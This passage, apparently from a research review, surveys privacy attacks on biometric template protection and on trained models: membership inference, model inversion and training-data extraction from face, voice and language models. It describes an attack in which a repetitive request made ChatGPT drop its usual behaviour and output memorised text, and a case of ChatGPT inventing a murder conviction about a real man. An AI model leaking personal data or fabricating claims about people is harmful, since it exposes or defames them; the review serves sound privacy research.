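Their false match rate implies that the condition does not hold for this version. If 4% of pairs of strangers match on four or more blocks, then two strangers share at least 0.16 blocks on average, so at least one of the 21 block positions must match in 1 in 131 pairs or more. The block at that position has at most about 7 bits of unpredictability. Since the hashing values are public, a thief can round the embeddings of many public faces, hash their blocks, and see which ones match the stolen hashes.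 PIPE instead gave the hashes themselves to an image generator, which could learn nothing from them. The most common block values may contain little information about a face, so it is unclear how much such an attack would reveal.

The guessing attack is even easier, because at a false match rate of 4% it needs only about 25 strangers' photographs on average. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge the impersonation risk but treat it as separate from privacy.

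### Comparison under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The bank encrypts each customer's embedding at enrolment and encrypts a new one at login. It then multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products to get an encrypted similarity score, without decrypting either embedding. Whoever holds the decryption key decrypts only that score and compares it with the threshold.

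Encrypting templates does not, in principle, make recognition less accurate, and a thief who has only the encrypted templates cannot read them. But encryption is designed to be reversible, so anyone with the key can recover the original embeddings in full. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel call this its greatest disadvantage, since a thief with a BioHashing key must still work out an approximation. Encryption therefore gives no protection under full disclosure, and it helps only if the bank keeps the key away from the templates, for example on a server run by a separate team or company. Stragapede and colleagues rejected encryption partly because a phone that has to recognise people offline cannot keep the key separate, and partly because the calculations are slow.

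Even if the key is safe, the system should return only yes or no, because exact scores would still allow the attack that uses 100 match scores.

### Designers' tests and outsiders' attacks

ISO/IEC 30136 accepts both theoretical analysis and simulated attacks as evidence of irreversibility. Gomez-Barrero warns that theoretical estimates often assume the bits of a template are independent and evenly distributed, although neighbouring bits in real templates are correlated. Simulated attacks can also mislead, since the earlier attack with a 0.8% success rate would have made the randomised fuzzy extractor look safe.

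*FaceCloak* (Banerjee, Jain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much a scheme's measured security depends on the choice of attack. At enrolment, the scheme trains a small neural network for each person, using the person's embedding, 50 altered copies of it and 50 unrelated or deliberately different embeddings. The network turns the embedding into 64 bits. The system stores the bits and the network, with no separate key. With ArcFace embeddings and a false match rate of 0.1%, the share of same-person pairs recognised fell only from 96.2% to 95.7%. Linkability was 0.003.

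To test whether the templates could be reversed, Banerjee and colleagues gave an attacker the network, the 64 stored bits and statistics about typical embeddings. The attacker adjusted a random starting vector until the network's output came close to the stored bits, with ten attempts for each of 500 templates. None of the resulting vectors matched the original embedding. This is good evidence that the templates resist that attack, and 64 bits are too few to determine the embedding's 512 numbers. But the researchers do not report whether the protected system would have accepted the vectors. Attackers defeated index-of-max hashing by finding vectors that the system accepted.

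The attacker also used the network only to compute outputs and did not examine its weights. The weights were trained on the enrolled person's own embedding and copies of it, so they may contain information that the 64 bits do not. A thorough test of this scheme would therefore have to include the attacks that machine-learning researchers use on trained models.

Designers have often tested their methods less thoroughly than this. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's survey of face template protection compares 40 lines of work, counting a paper and its follow-ups as one. Only 11 tested irreversibility with a simulated attack. Most relied on estimates such as the number of guesses needed to find a key, which doesn't measure resistance to attacks that avoid guessing.

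Only seven of the 40 linked to code for reproducing the work. The survey, which did not include replication attempts, concludes that most of the published results would be difficult to replicate. Outsiders need the same material to build an attack on a particular scheme. Atighehchi and colleagues could test their attack on the fingerprint features used for the original security claims because the designers of index-of-max hashing had provided those features.

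## Experiments that test whether a person was in the training data

The risk to people in the training data, unlike the risk to enrolled people, is that somebody can show from the trained model alone that their data went into it. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's behaviour on training data with its behaviour on similar data that the developers did not use. Data that is similar enough is hard to find, and several early successes came from differences between the two sets and had little to do with what the model had retained.

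### The likelihood-ratio attack

A test that classifies a record as a member of the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low gives many false positives, because some records are easy for any model to predict and others are hard for all of them, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. For example, a language model can predict a standard cookie notice well whether or not it trained on that particular notice.

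Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced a test that judges each record by its own standard. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target model, each on a random half of a large pool of data. About half of the reference models therefore train on a given record x, and the other half do not. If p is a model's confidence in the right answer for x, its score is

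s = log(p / (1 − p))

According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), this formula makes the scores roughly follow a bell curve. There is one curve for the models trained with x and another for those trained without it. The tester then computes the target model's score and asks which curve makes that score more likely:

Λ = P(s | trained with x) / P(s | trained without x)

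If Λ exceeds a threshold, the test counts x as a member. The threshold sets the false positive rate.

Suppose all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. For an unusual record, reference models score 2 on average when trained without it and 4 when trained with it. For an easy record, the averages are 6 and 6.2. If the target model scores 4.5 on the unusual record, Λ is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. If it scores 6.5 on the easy one, Λ is 1.08, which is almost no evidence. A single loss threshold for all records would rank the easy record as the more likely member because its loss is lower.

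The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, supports this use of the ratio. As *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) explains, no other test of the same score finds more members at the same false positive rate. This assumes that the tester has the right curves, so the reference models must closely resemble the target. Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should report the share of members found at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower. At such rates their attack was ten times more powerful than earlier ones. (Differential privacy limits how far apart the two curves can be.)

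The attack can take a lot of computation because it may need tens or hundreds of reference models. A developer who wants only a rough warning can divide the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that this ratio is closely related to the attack's success. Because the ratio compares averages, it doesn't identify which records are exposed.

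### Testing for a person instead of a record

The likelihood-ratio attack requires the exact record. A woman who suspects that a surveillance company trained a model on pictures of her usually has other pictures of herself, but not those. In *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*, Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022) therefore tested whether any image of a person was in the training data by using images of that person that were not in it.

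Li and colleagues studied models that recognise pedestrians across different cameras. Training these models pulls the embeddings of one person's pictures together, and some of this effect carries over to other pictures of the same person. The embeddings of a person in the training data should therefore form a tighter cluster than a stranger's. For each person, Li and colleagues measured the average distance between embeddings and the average distance from the embeddings to the cluster's centre. They used models each trained on 150 people, and compared those people with 150 others.

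When the tester had none of the training images, the test was right 66.9% of the time on one dataset and 74.3% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. When the tester had all of them, it was right 91.7% and 78.1% of the time. Tests for whether a particular record was in the training data can therefore be much more accurate than tests for whether a person was. A study that tests for people using their own training images overstates what an outsider with other images of them could learn.

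### Öztürk and Marcel's 180 face models

A deployed face model usually returns only embeddings. Its developers discard the part of the network that told the people in the training data apart, so an outsider cannot measure the model's loss and must look for traces of training in the embeddings. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026) measured how much the clusters of embeddings reveal about whether a person was in the training data, and what determines the amount. Earlier face studies had reported accuracies of up to 99% in identifying who was in the training data, but they tested only a handful of models.

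They trained 180 models on WebFace4M, a collection of about 4 million photographs of 205,990 people. The models covered every combination of three network sizes, three loss functions, four training lengths (5, 10, 20 or 40 passes through the data) and five numbers of training individuals, from 1,000 to the whole collection. For each person tested, they computed four statistics from the embeddings e₁ to e_k of that person's photographs:

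- The average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings.
- A concentration parameter, κ ≈ R(512 − R²)/(1 − R²), where R is the length of the average embedding. R is 1 if all the embeddings coincide and falls as they spread out.
- The average similarity between each embedding and the centre of the person's other embeddings, adjusted in the same way as in the training loss. For one loss function this is 64 · cos(θ + 0.5), where θ is the angle between the two.
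- An imitation of the training loss itself, which also takes into account how close the embeddings are to other people in the test.

The first two need only the embeddings. The last two also need two settings from training, which developers often publish.

To make the comparison fair, Öztürk and Marcel took both groups' photographs from WebFace4M, using up to 2,500 people the model had trained on and 2,500 it had not. The table gives the results after 40 passes, as ranges over the nine combinations of network size and loss function.

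| Training individuals | AUC of the best single statistic | AUC of all four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

When a model is trained on 1,000 people, the test separates members from non-members almost perfectly, but such a model is too inaccurate to be worth deploying. On the AgeDB photographs, the smallest network with a common loss function had an equal error rate of 27.1% when trained on 1,000 people and 3.1% when trained on 100,000. Adding people improved recognition and reduced this kind of leakage. The table stops at 100,000 because training on the whole collection would leave no non-members from the same source.

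Leakage increased with the number of passes. From 5 to 40 passes, the AUC for average pairwise similarity rose by 0.38 with 10,000 people and by 0.16 with 100,000. Across all 180 models, network size and loss function explained little of the variation. But in the same-source test with 100,000 people, the best statistic reached 0.71 to 0.73 on the largest network and 0.64 or 0.65 on the smallest, so size may matter more for models of realistic quality.

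Öztürk and Marcel combined the statistics using a small neural network trained on people whose membership they knew. An outside auditor doesn't have such examples for the target model and would have to train a similar model to get them. The researchers also split WebFace4M by person, so they apparently measured members' clusters on the training photographs themselves. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that somebody with only other photographs of herself should expect a weaker signal. However, the four statistics describe only the shape of a cluster, and a test that used the full embeddings might find more.

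The study reports AUC but not the share of members found at a low false positive rate. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 would mean finding about 3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an AUC of 0.71 would mean finding about 1%.

### When the photographs differ

Öztürk and Marcel also tested non-members from a different source. They used a collection of 500 people, none of them in the training data, that shows each person from the front and in profile. Adding the profile pictures spread out each person's embeddings. This made the non-members easier to tell from the members, although the model and its training had not changed.

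An AUC cannot rise above 1, so the size of this effect depends on the starting point. The researchers therefore converted the AUCs to positions on a bell curve, took the difference, and added it to the same-source result for 100,000 people, which they put at 0.71:

AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.71) + Φ⁻¹(AUC with profiles) − Φ⁻¹(AUC with frontal pictures only))

The answer is about 0.97, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Pose alone can therefore add 0.26, while training had added only 0.21 to the 0.5 expected by chance. A similar comparison for image quality, with one picture in each pair artificially degraded, gave an increase of 0.22.

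An audit that compared press photographs of celebrities in the training data with holiday snapshots of people outside it could wrongly indicate a large leak in a model that leaks very little. Someone who tests her own photographs could also be misled, because if they all come from one sitting, her embeddings will cluster tightly whether or not the model trained on her.

### Voices

*SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) found a similar signal in speaker recognition models, which learn in much the same way as face models. Its test combines 103 measures of how similar a speaker's recordings are to each other and how different they are from other people's. None of the recordings tested had been in the training data. On five systems, each trained on 1,222 speakers from the VoxCeleb-2 collection, the test identified between 5.6% and 33.8% of training speakers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.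 These figures are imprecise because 0.1% of the non-members is only about one person.

The test found only 1.6% to 10.5% on a Chinese collection, which had the same number of speakers as VoxCeleb-2 but about 16 training recordings per speaker instead of about 95. Chen and colleagues suspect the number of recordings explains the difference, although the language differed too.

Speech synthesis models can leak more when developers adapt them to a small set of voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted three such models and tested them using only the speech the models produced. The AUC for detecting whether a speaker was in the adaptation data was always above 0.80 and close to 1 in the strongest cases. For detecting whether a particular recording was in the data, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.90, even when the non-members were other recordings of the same speakers.

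Membership tests on voice data can mislead in the same way as tests on photographs. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested models that take sound as input and answer in text. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, membership tests on one model reached an AUC of 0.938. But a simple classifier reached 0.998 without using the model, because the official training and test recordings sound different. On two datasets without such differences, the membership tests scored between 0.489 and 0.524.

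The three researchers conclude that these models retain the combination of a particular voice and particular words, because the signal disappeared when they replaced the voice with a synthetic one. The evidence for this is weak, since the signal was clearly above chance only on datasets where the training and test recordings also differed somewhat.

### How early tests on language models went wrong

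Researchers who test a finished language model usually can't choose its training data, so they have to identify members and non-members after training. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Several attacks seemed to work well on this and similar benchmarks, with AUCs of about 0.8.

The members and non-members also differ in age, which the text itself can reveal. An article that mentions a recent election, for example, must be new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested classifiers that saw only the texts, not the language model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that counted words found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack found. An attack can do well on such a benchmark by detecting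 the age of a text, so its success isn't evidence that the model leaks its training data.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing duplicates can also make the two groups differ. If both copies of a rare document fall in the training set, the developers delete one. If both fall in the comparison set, and the developers check that set only against the training data, both stay. On some benchmarks built this way, word counts alone distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.86.

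Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using models whose developers publish the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. The order is random, so the texts used before and after a copy was saved are alike, except that the copy was trained only on the earlier ones. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. The researchers also ran six published attacks on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

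Membership is not sharply defined for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may largely repeat one inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text may still contain its sensitive details. If a newspaper article about a man's trial was left out but ten rewritten versions were included, a correct "non-member" result for the article would falsely reassure him that the model had not been trained on accounts of his trial.

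### Stronger attacks on language models

None of those six attacks used a full set of reference models, because training one usually takes too much computing power for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the attacks failed because they were weak or because of the nature of the models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on random subsets of a large collection of web text, and used 128 of them in each likelihood-ratio attack. They trained the target models on each text once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

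| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beats chance at every model size but never reaches 0.7. Its results don't rise or fall steadily with size, so they are a poor basis for predicting how it would perform on the far larger models that companies now sell. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training data fixed at 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more exposed. Exposure may therefore depend on a model's size relative to the amount of training data.

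Training on the same texts repeatedly made them easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after training on every text once, and 0.744 after training on half as many texts twice each. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Verdicts on single texts were unstable. For many members, the attack had close to a 50% chance of recognising them correctly, and a different random order of the training data could reverse the verdict. Brännvall and colleagues raise the same concern about membership tests in general, because the tests get their statistical power from many records and provide much weaker evidence about any one of them. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 287 were not members.

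### Training on a document by coin flip

Rerunning the entire training of a large model to remove one document is impractical. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to doing so for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. To choose these, they matched candidate documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then included one from each pair at random. The institute's original model served as a nearly ideal reference.

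The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the chosen document once. In 85.4% of pairs, that document had become more predictable than its partner. Training therefore affected most of the chosen documents, but usually too little to identify them. With the ideal reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767 and found 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. Allowing for how much each document's score fluctuates from token to token raised these shares to 8.8% and 2.9%.

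In practice, testers don't have the ideal reference model. The AUC was 0.745 when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 0.603 when it was the published copy of the model from just before this stage of training. Without any reference model, the best method reached 0.566.

The test's success also depended on the kind of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 5.5% of scientific papers. Training raised the average predictability of both about equally, but the papers' scores varied much more. Later instruction training, which turns such a model into a chatbot, preserved 89% of the average effect.

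A set of documents is much easier to test than a single one, because the random variation averages out. Detecting the training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, took 13 matched pairs with the ideal reference and 87 with the published earlier copy.

These numbers depend on comparing the tested documents with similar ones. Scientific papers that the model had never trained on also became more predictable, because it had trained on other scientific papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of including a paper in the training data (0.042 against 0.023 in log-likelihood per token). When the researchers compared 13 papers that had never been in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents would not correct this error, because their likelihoods all shift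 in the same direction.

### How often a positive result is right

Someone who receives a positive result from a membership test wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends on the test's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) and also on π, the share of members among the people or records tested:

share of correct flags = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose a test finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an auditor applies it to 200,000 people. If half of them are members, the test flags 5,000 members and 100 non-members, so about 98% of the flags are right. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 100 of the 2,000 members and 198 of the 198,000 non-members, so about 34% of the flags are right. If one in a thousand is a member, about 5% are right.

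Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes positive results look more reliable than they would be in a search through a large population. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, at a false positive rate of 1%, 79% of the documents flagged as members would be members if half of all the documents tested were, but only 0.8% would be if one in 500 were.

When one person asks about herself, π is the probability, before the test, that she was in the training data. If she knows that the developers collected photographs from a website where she had posted hers, a positive result can be convincing. The same result is much less convincing for somebody picked at random. A negative result barely changes the probability in either case. If the probability was 50% beforehand, a negative result from the test that finds 5% of members lowers it only to 48.7%.

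### Repetition and exposure in the two fields

The higher figures for faces may reflect repetition rather than a greater tendency of face models to leak. WebFace4M has about 19 photographs per person on average, so 40 passes through the data amount to nearly 800 exposures per person. Most of the language-model results concern documents used only once in training. When Banaei and colleagues varied how many times they inserted scientific papers, the share of papers found at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The last figures are rough because they come from about 100 pairs each.

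People with more data in the training set also seem to be more exposed. In one of the pedestrian datasets, Li and colleagues found 69% of the people with 22 to 63 training images and 45% of those with eight to ten. In the other, they found 97% of the people with the most images and 76% of those with the fewest. A public figure with thousands of pictures online may therefore be more exposed than a private person with two.

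People were harder to detect in the face models when the training set was larger. The AUC fell from almost 1 with 1,000 people to about 0.7 with 100,000. The pattern for text was less regular. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of one size on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends. Texts seen late in training were also easier to detect in their experiments. Banaei and colleagues also saw the effect of early documents fade during training, but that effect was larger to begin with because the model's weights changed in bigger steps early on. By the end of training, early and late documents were about equally detectable.

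Hayes and colleagues found that the most exposed texts tended to be long and to contain rarer words, while Banaei and colleagues had the most success with short, formulaic posts. The second study suggests that both can be true. More text from one document helps, since using 4,096 tokens of the scientific papers instead of 16 raised the AUC from 0.587 to 0.726. But StackExchange posts vary so little in their scores that even a short one can stand out.

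Öztürk and Marcel found that, among people outside the training data, the cluster statistics differed between ethnic groups, slightly for three statistics and moderately for the fourth. A threshold set on one group could therefore wrongly flag more people in another as training members. Öztürk and Marcel do not report which training individuals were easiest to detect.

The language-model experiments also don't address whether any data about a given person was in the training set, which Li and colleagues studied for images. The test on a set of documents comes closest. Someone with a dozen of their own blog posts could in principle use it, but would need a good reference model and a dozen similar posts that were certainly not in the training data. The person's unpublished drafts might work if they match the published posts in style and date.

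## Recovering training records from models in the laboratory and in use

Someone who runs a membership test must already have the record, or at least other data about the same person. An attacker who has only the model may instead try to recover training data from it. Researchers have reported three kinds of recovery, which are easy to confuse. Model inversion produces a typical example of a class, such as the face that goes with a name. Reconstruction from weights recovers training examples from a small network's parameters. Extraction gets a large generative model to output text or images that it has memorised.

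### A face for a name

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked a classifier that named 40 people from their photographs. The attacker knows one of the names and begins with a blank image x. A program then changes the pixels step by step to lower

c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the classifier's confidence that x shows the named person. The result was a blurred face. Crowd workers tried to pick the person out of a line-up, and the most skilled of them succeeded in up to 95% of cases.

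The attack recovered a likeness of a real person in the training data, but none of the training photographs. It worked because each class contained only one person. If the class were "patients with diabetes", the same method would produce a typical patient who doesn't exist. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, note that inversion is hard to distinguish from generalisation. A classifier that recognises someone in new photographs must have learned something about what they look like.

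In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Zhang, Jia and colleagues improved the reconstructed pictures by searching only among images that a face generator could produce. They trained the generator on public photographs of other people. Researchers usually count such an attack as successful when a second classifier, trained on the same people as the attacked model, gives the reconstruction the right name. A match shows a resemblance, but some of the convincing detail comes from the generator, as in embedding inversion. The attack also needs a model that outputs names or classes, and most deployed face models return only embeddings.

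### Working back from the weights

Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training pictures from the weights of small networks that sorted images into two groups. They relied on a theoretical result about certain simple networks. If training continues long enough, the weights θ approach, up to scale, a weighted sum over the training examples:

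θ ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and ∇f(xᵢ) is the change in the weights that would most increase the network's output for that picture. The factors λᵢ are zero except for the pictures closest to the boundary between the two groups. An attacker who has θ can search for pictures and factors that make the two sides of the equation equal.

In one experiment, researchers reconstructed training data from a network trained on 500 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Many of the reconstructions were recognisable copies of the training pictures. The network had about four million weights, while the pictures together contained only about 1.5 million numbers, so the attacker had more equations than unknowns. The method lacks this advantage with face models and language models, which train on far more data than they have weights.

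In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave an attacker every training record except one, and the attacker recovered the missing record. Differential privacy guards against attackers who know this much, but few real attackers would. The records were handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, so the experiments did not expose an identifiable person.

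### Early extraction from text and image models

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece in some form, and the piece is extracted when the model reproduces it in its outputs. Weights can therefore hold memorised data that nobody has extracted.

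Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that extraction could expose real people. They generated 600,000 texts with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked memorised. OpenAI helped to confirm from the original data that 604 of these contained training text. Excluding news stories, 46 contained people's names, and 16 contained contact details of private individuals.

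Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported an attack on ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). An odd, repetitive request made the chatbot abandon its usual behaviour and output memorised text. The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they checked the passages against a ten-terabyte collection of web text. They examined 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained some that appeared in the same collection. That percentage is a poor guide to ordinary use because the outputs were produced by an attack.

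Image generators can also reproduce photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. They generated 500 images from each caption and compared them with the training pictures. They found about a hundred near-copies, or roughly one per 3,500 captions, even though they had chosen the pictures most likely to be memorised. Of these near-copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. They also tried 500 unusual pictures on Google's Imagen and recovered three that had appeared only once in its training data.

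### Synthetic faces that belong to someone

Researchers train recognition systems on generated faces partly because collecting real faces from the web raises privacy concerns, but the generators have usually learned from real faces. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) examined six such synthetic datasets. It used a face model to find the generated images closest to the generators' training photographs, then inspected the closest pairs. Each dataset contained several images leaked from the training photographs.

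A high match score alone would be weak evidence. Comparing 500,000 generated faces with 70,000 training photographs makes 35 billion pairs, and at a false match rate of one in a million, about 35,000 would match by chance. A generated face that also has the same pose, lighting and hair as a particular training photograph is much harder to explain as a coincidence. A useful control would compare the generated faces with the faces of equally many real people the generator had never trained on. If the closest matches were just as close, training would not be the explanation.

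A generator can also expose someone without copying a photograph. *This Person (Probably) Exists* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether generated faces had the same identity as people in the training data when the picture was new. In both studies, the people at risk are those in the generator's training data, who might find their own face in a dataset that its publisher describes as containing no real people. A few clear copies show that this can happen, but not how likely it is for an average person in the training set.

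### Memorised, guessed or invented

Cooper says a claim of text extraction usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Email addresses and phone numbers are much shorter, so researchers need some other way to rule out guesses.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven older open models, with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. They checked the models' outputs against 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails. In one setting, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses in 5,000 attempts, but only 27 were real Enron addresses. Some of the others may have come from elsewhere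 in the Pile, so 27 is a lower bound on the number of leaked addresses, but counting every string that looks like an address would greatly exaggerate the leak.

Even when a model outputs a real email address, it may have guessed it, because many companies build addresses from first and last names. Makhlouf and colleagues count the address as leaked either way, on the grounds that a real person's contact details have come out. That makes sense for judging whether someone might receive unwanted email, but it doesn't show that the model's weights hold the address. Phone numbers can also be guessed. If an office's numbers differ only in their last four digits and 2,000 of the 10,000 possible numbers are in use, one random guess in five will be a number in use.

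Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains. Their overlap score is roughly

c = length of the longest string shared by prompt and detail / length of the detail

If a web page lists the fax number 555 0142 just before the phone number 555 0143, the two share six of seven digits and c is 0.86. A model can get the phone number right by copying the fax number and changing one digit.

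They tested multilingual models on contact details in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Where the overlap was below 0.5, almost nothing was reproduced. When the prompt gave a person's name or other contact details but not the original text, the success rate for addresses was at most 0.06%. About 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's name.

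Discarding every case with a high overlap could exclude real memorisation, because a model may have memorised an address even if it is just the person's name. More convincingly, the models could also reproduce details of people outside the training data when the cues were strong. At the same level of overlap, the probabilities they gave to details from inside and outside the training data followed nearly the same pattern. Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain most reported leaks. They tested only the models' outputs, so their result does not rule out attacks that examine the weights.

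Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found much higher rates in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, and gave models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, including 19.6% of the email addresses. They used different models and data from Luo and colleagues, and did not control for cues in the preceding text. Their figures are best read as the success rate, including lucky guesses, of an attacker who already has most of the document.

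Models also generate false statements about people. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint after ChatGPT described a Norwegian man as having been convicted of murdering two of his children. The crime was fictional, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Those details might have come from training data, a web search or chance, and the answer alone doesn't show which. An invented conviction can harm a person at least as much as a leaked address, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised a record about them.

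### Planted biographies

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the records themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same web text, adding extra documents for one model in each pair. These included biographies of fictitious people, with details such as birthplace, university, occupation, email address and a long random identification number. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also added biographical passages about real applicants to the European Court of Human Rights.

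The models without the additions serve as a control, which studies of real contact details often lack. These models could sometimes guess a fictitious person's nationality from the name, so a correct nationality is poor evidence of memorisation. The random identification number is a much better test because a model could not guess it.

Models answered much more accurately when the attacker already had more information. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, was close to 100% accurate on biographies inserted 16 times when the prompt supplied most of the biography. This held for the court cases too. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only a person's name. Models could reproduce the identification number when given the rest of the biography, but never from the name alone. An attacker who already has part of someone's record is therefore a greater danger to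 people in the training data.

Recovery also depended on the type of detail. In a multiple-choice test with 15 similar-looking email addresses, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose the right one 86% of the time for heavily repeated biographies, compared with about 7% for guessing. Occupations were much harder, and models given the name and nationality chose the right one less than half the time. Details near the end of a biography were generally harder to recover from a name. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes how to remove this effect by including the four facts about each of 400 invented people in all 24 possible orders.

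When Wei and colleagues inserted differently worded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies, the larger model could still answer questions about the people. With many repetitions, it did better when given only a name than the model trained on identical copies. Deleting exact duplicates may therefore leave many repetitions of the same personal facts in the training data.

The researchers also inserted chats between invented users and tested whether a model would reveal what the users were like. When given a username, the model chose the right personality description about as often as it would by guessing. But when given a description, it picked the right username out of ten up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Testing with only one type of question can therefore miss information that another type would reveal.

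### What makes a record easier to recover

Repetition has the clearest effect on recovery. Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each Enron detail occurred in the training data. The table shows the share of details that appeared at least once in 315,000 outputs from all seven models.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
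| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

An address in an email signature recurs in every message and every quoted reply, so a busy correspondent's address can easily occur often enough to fall in the bottom row. The rates in the top three rows hardly change. If memorisation explained those recoveries, the rate should have been noticeably higher for five occurrences than for one. Many may instead be correct guesses, but the study has no comparison with people outside the training data to confirm this.

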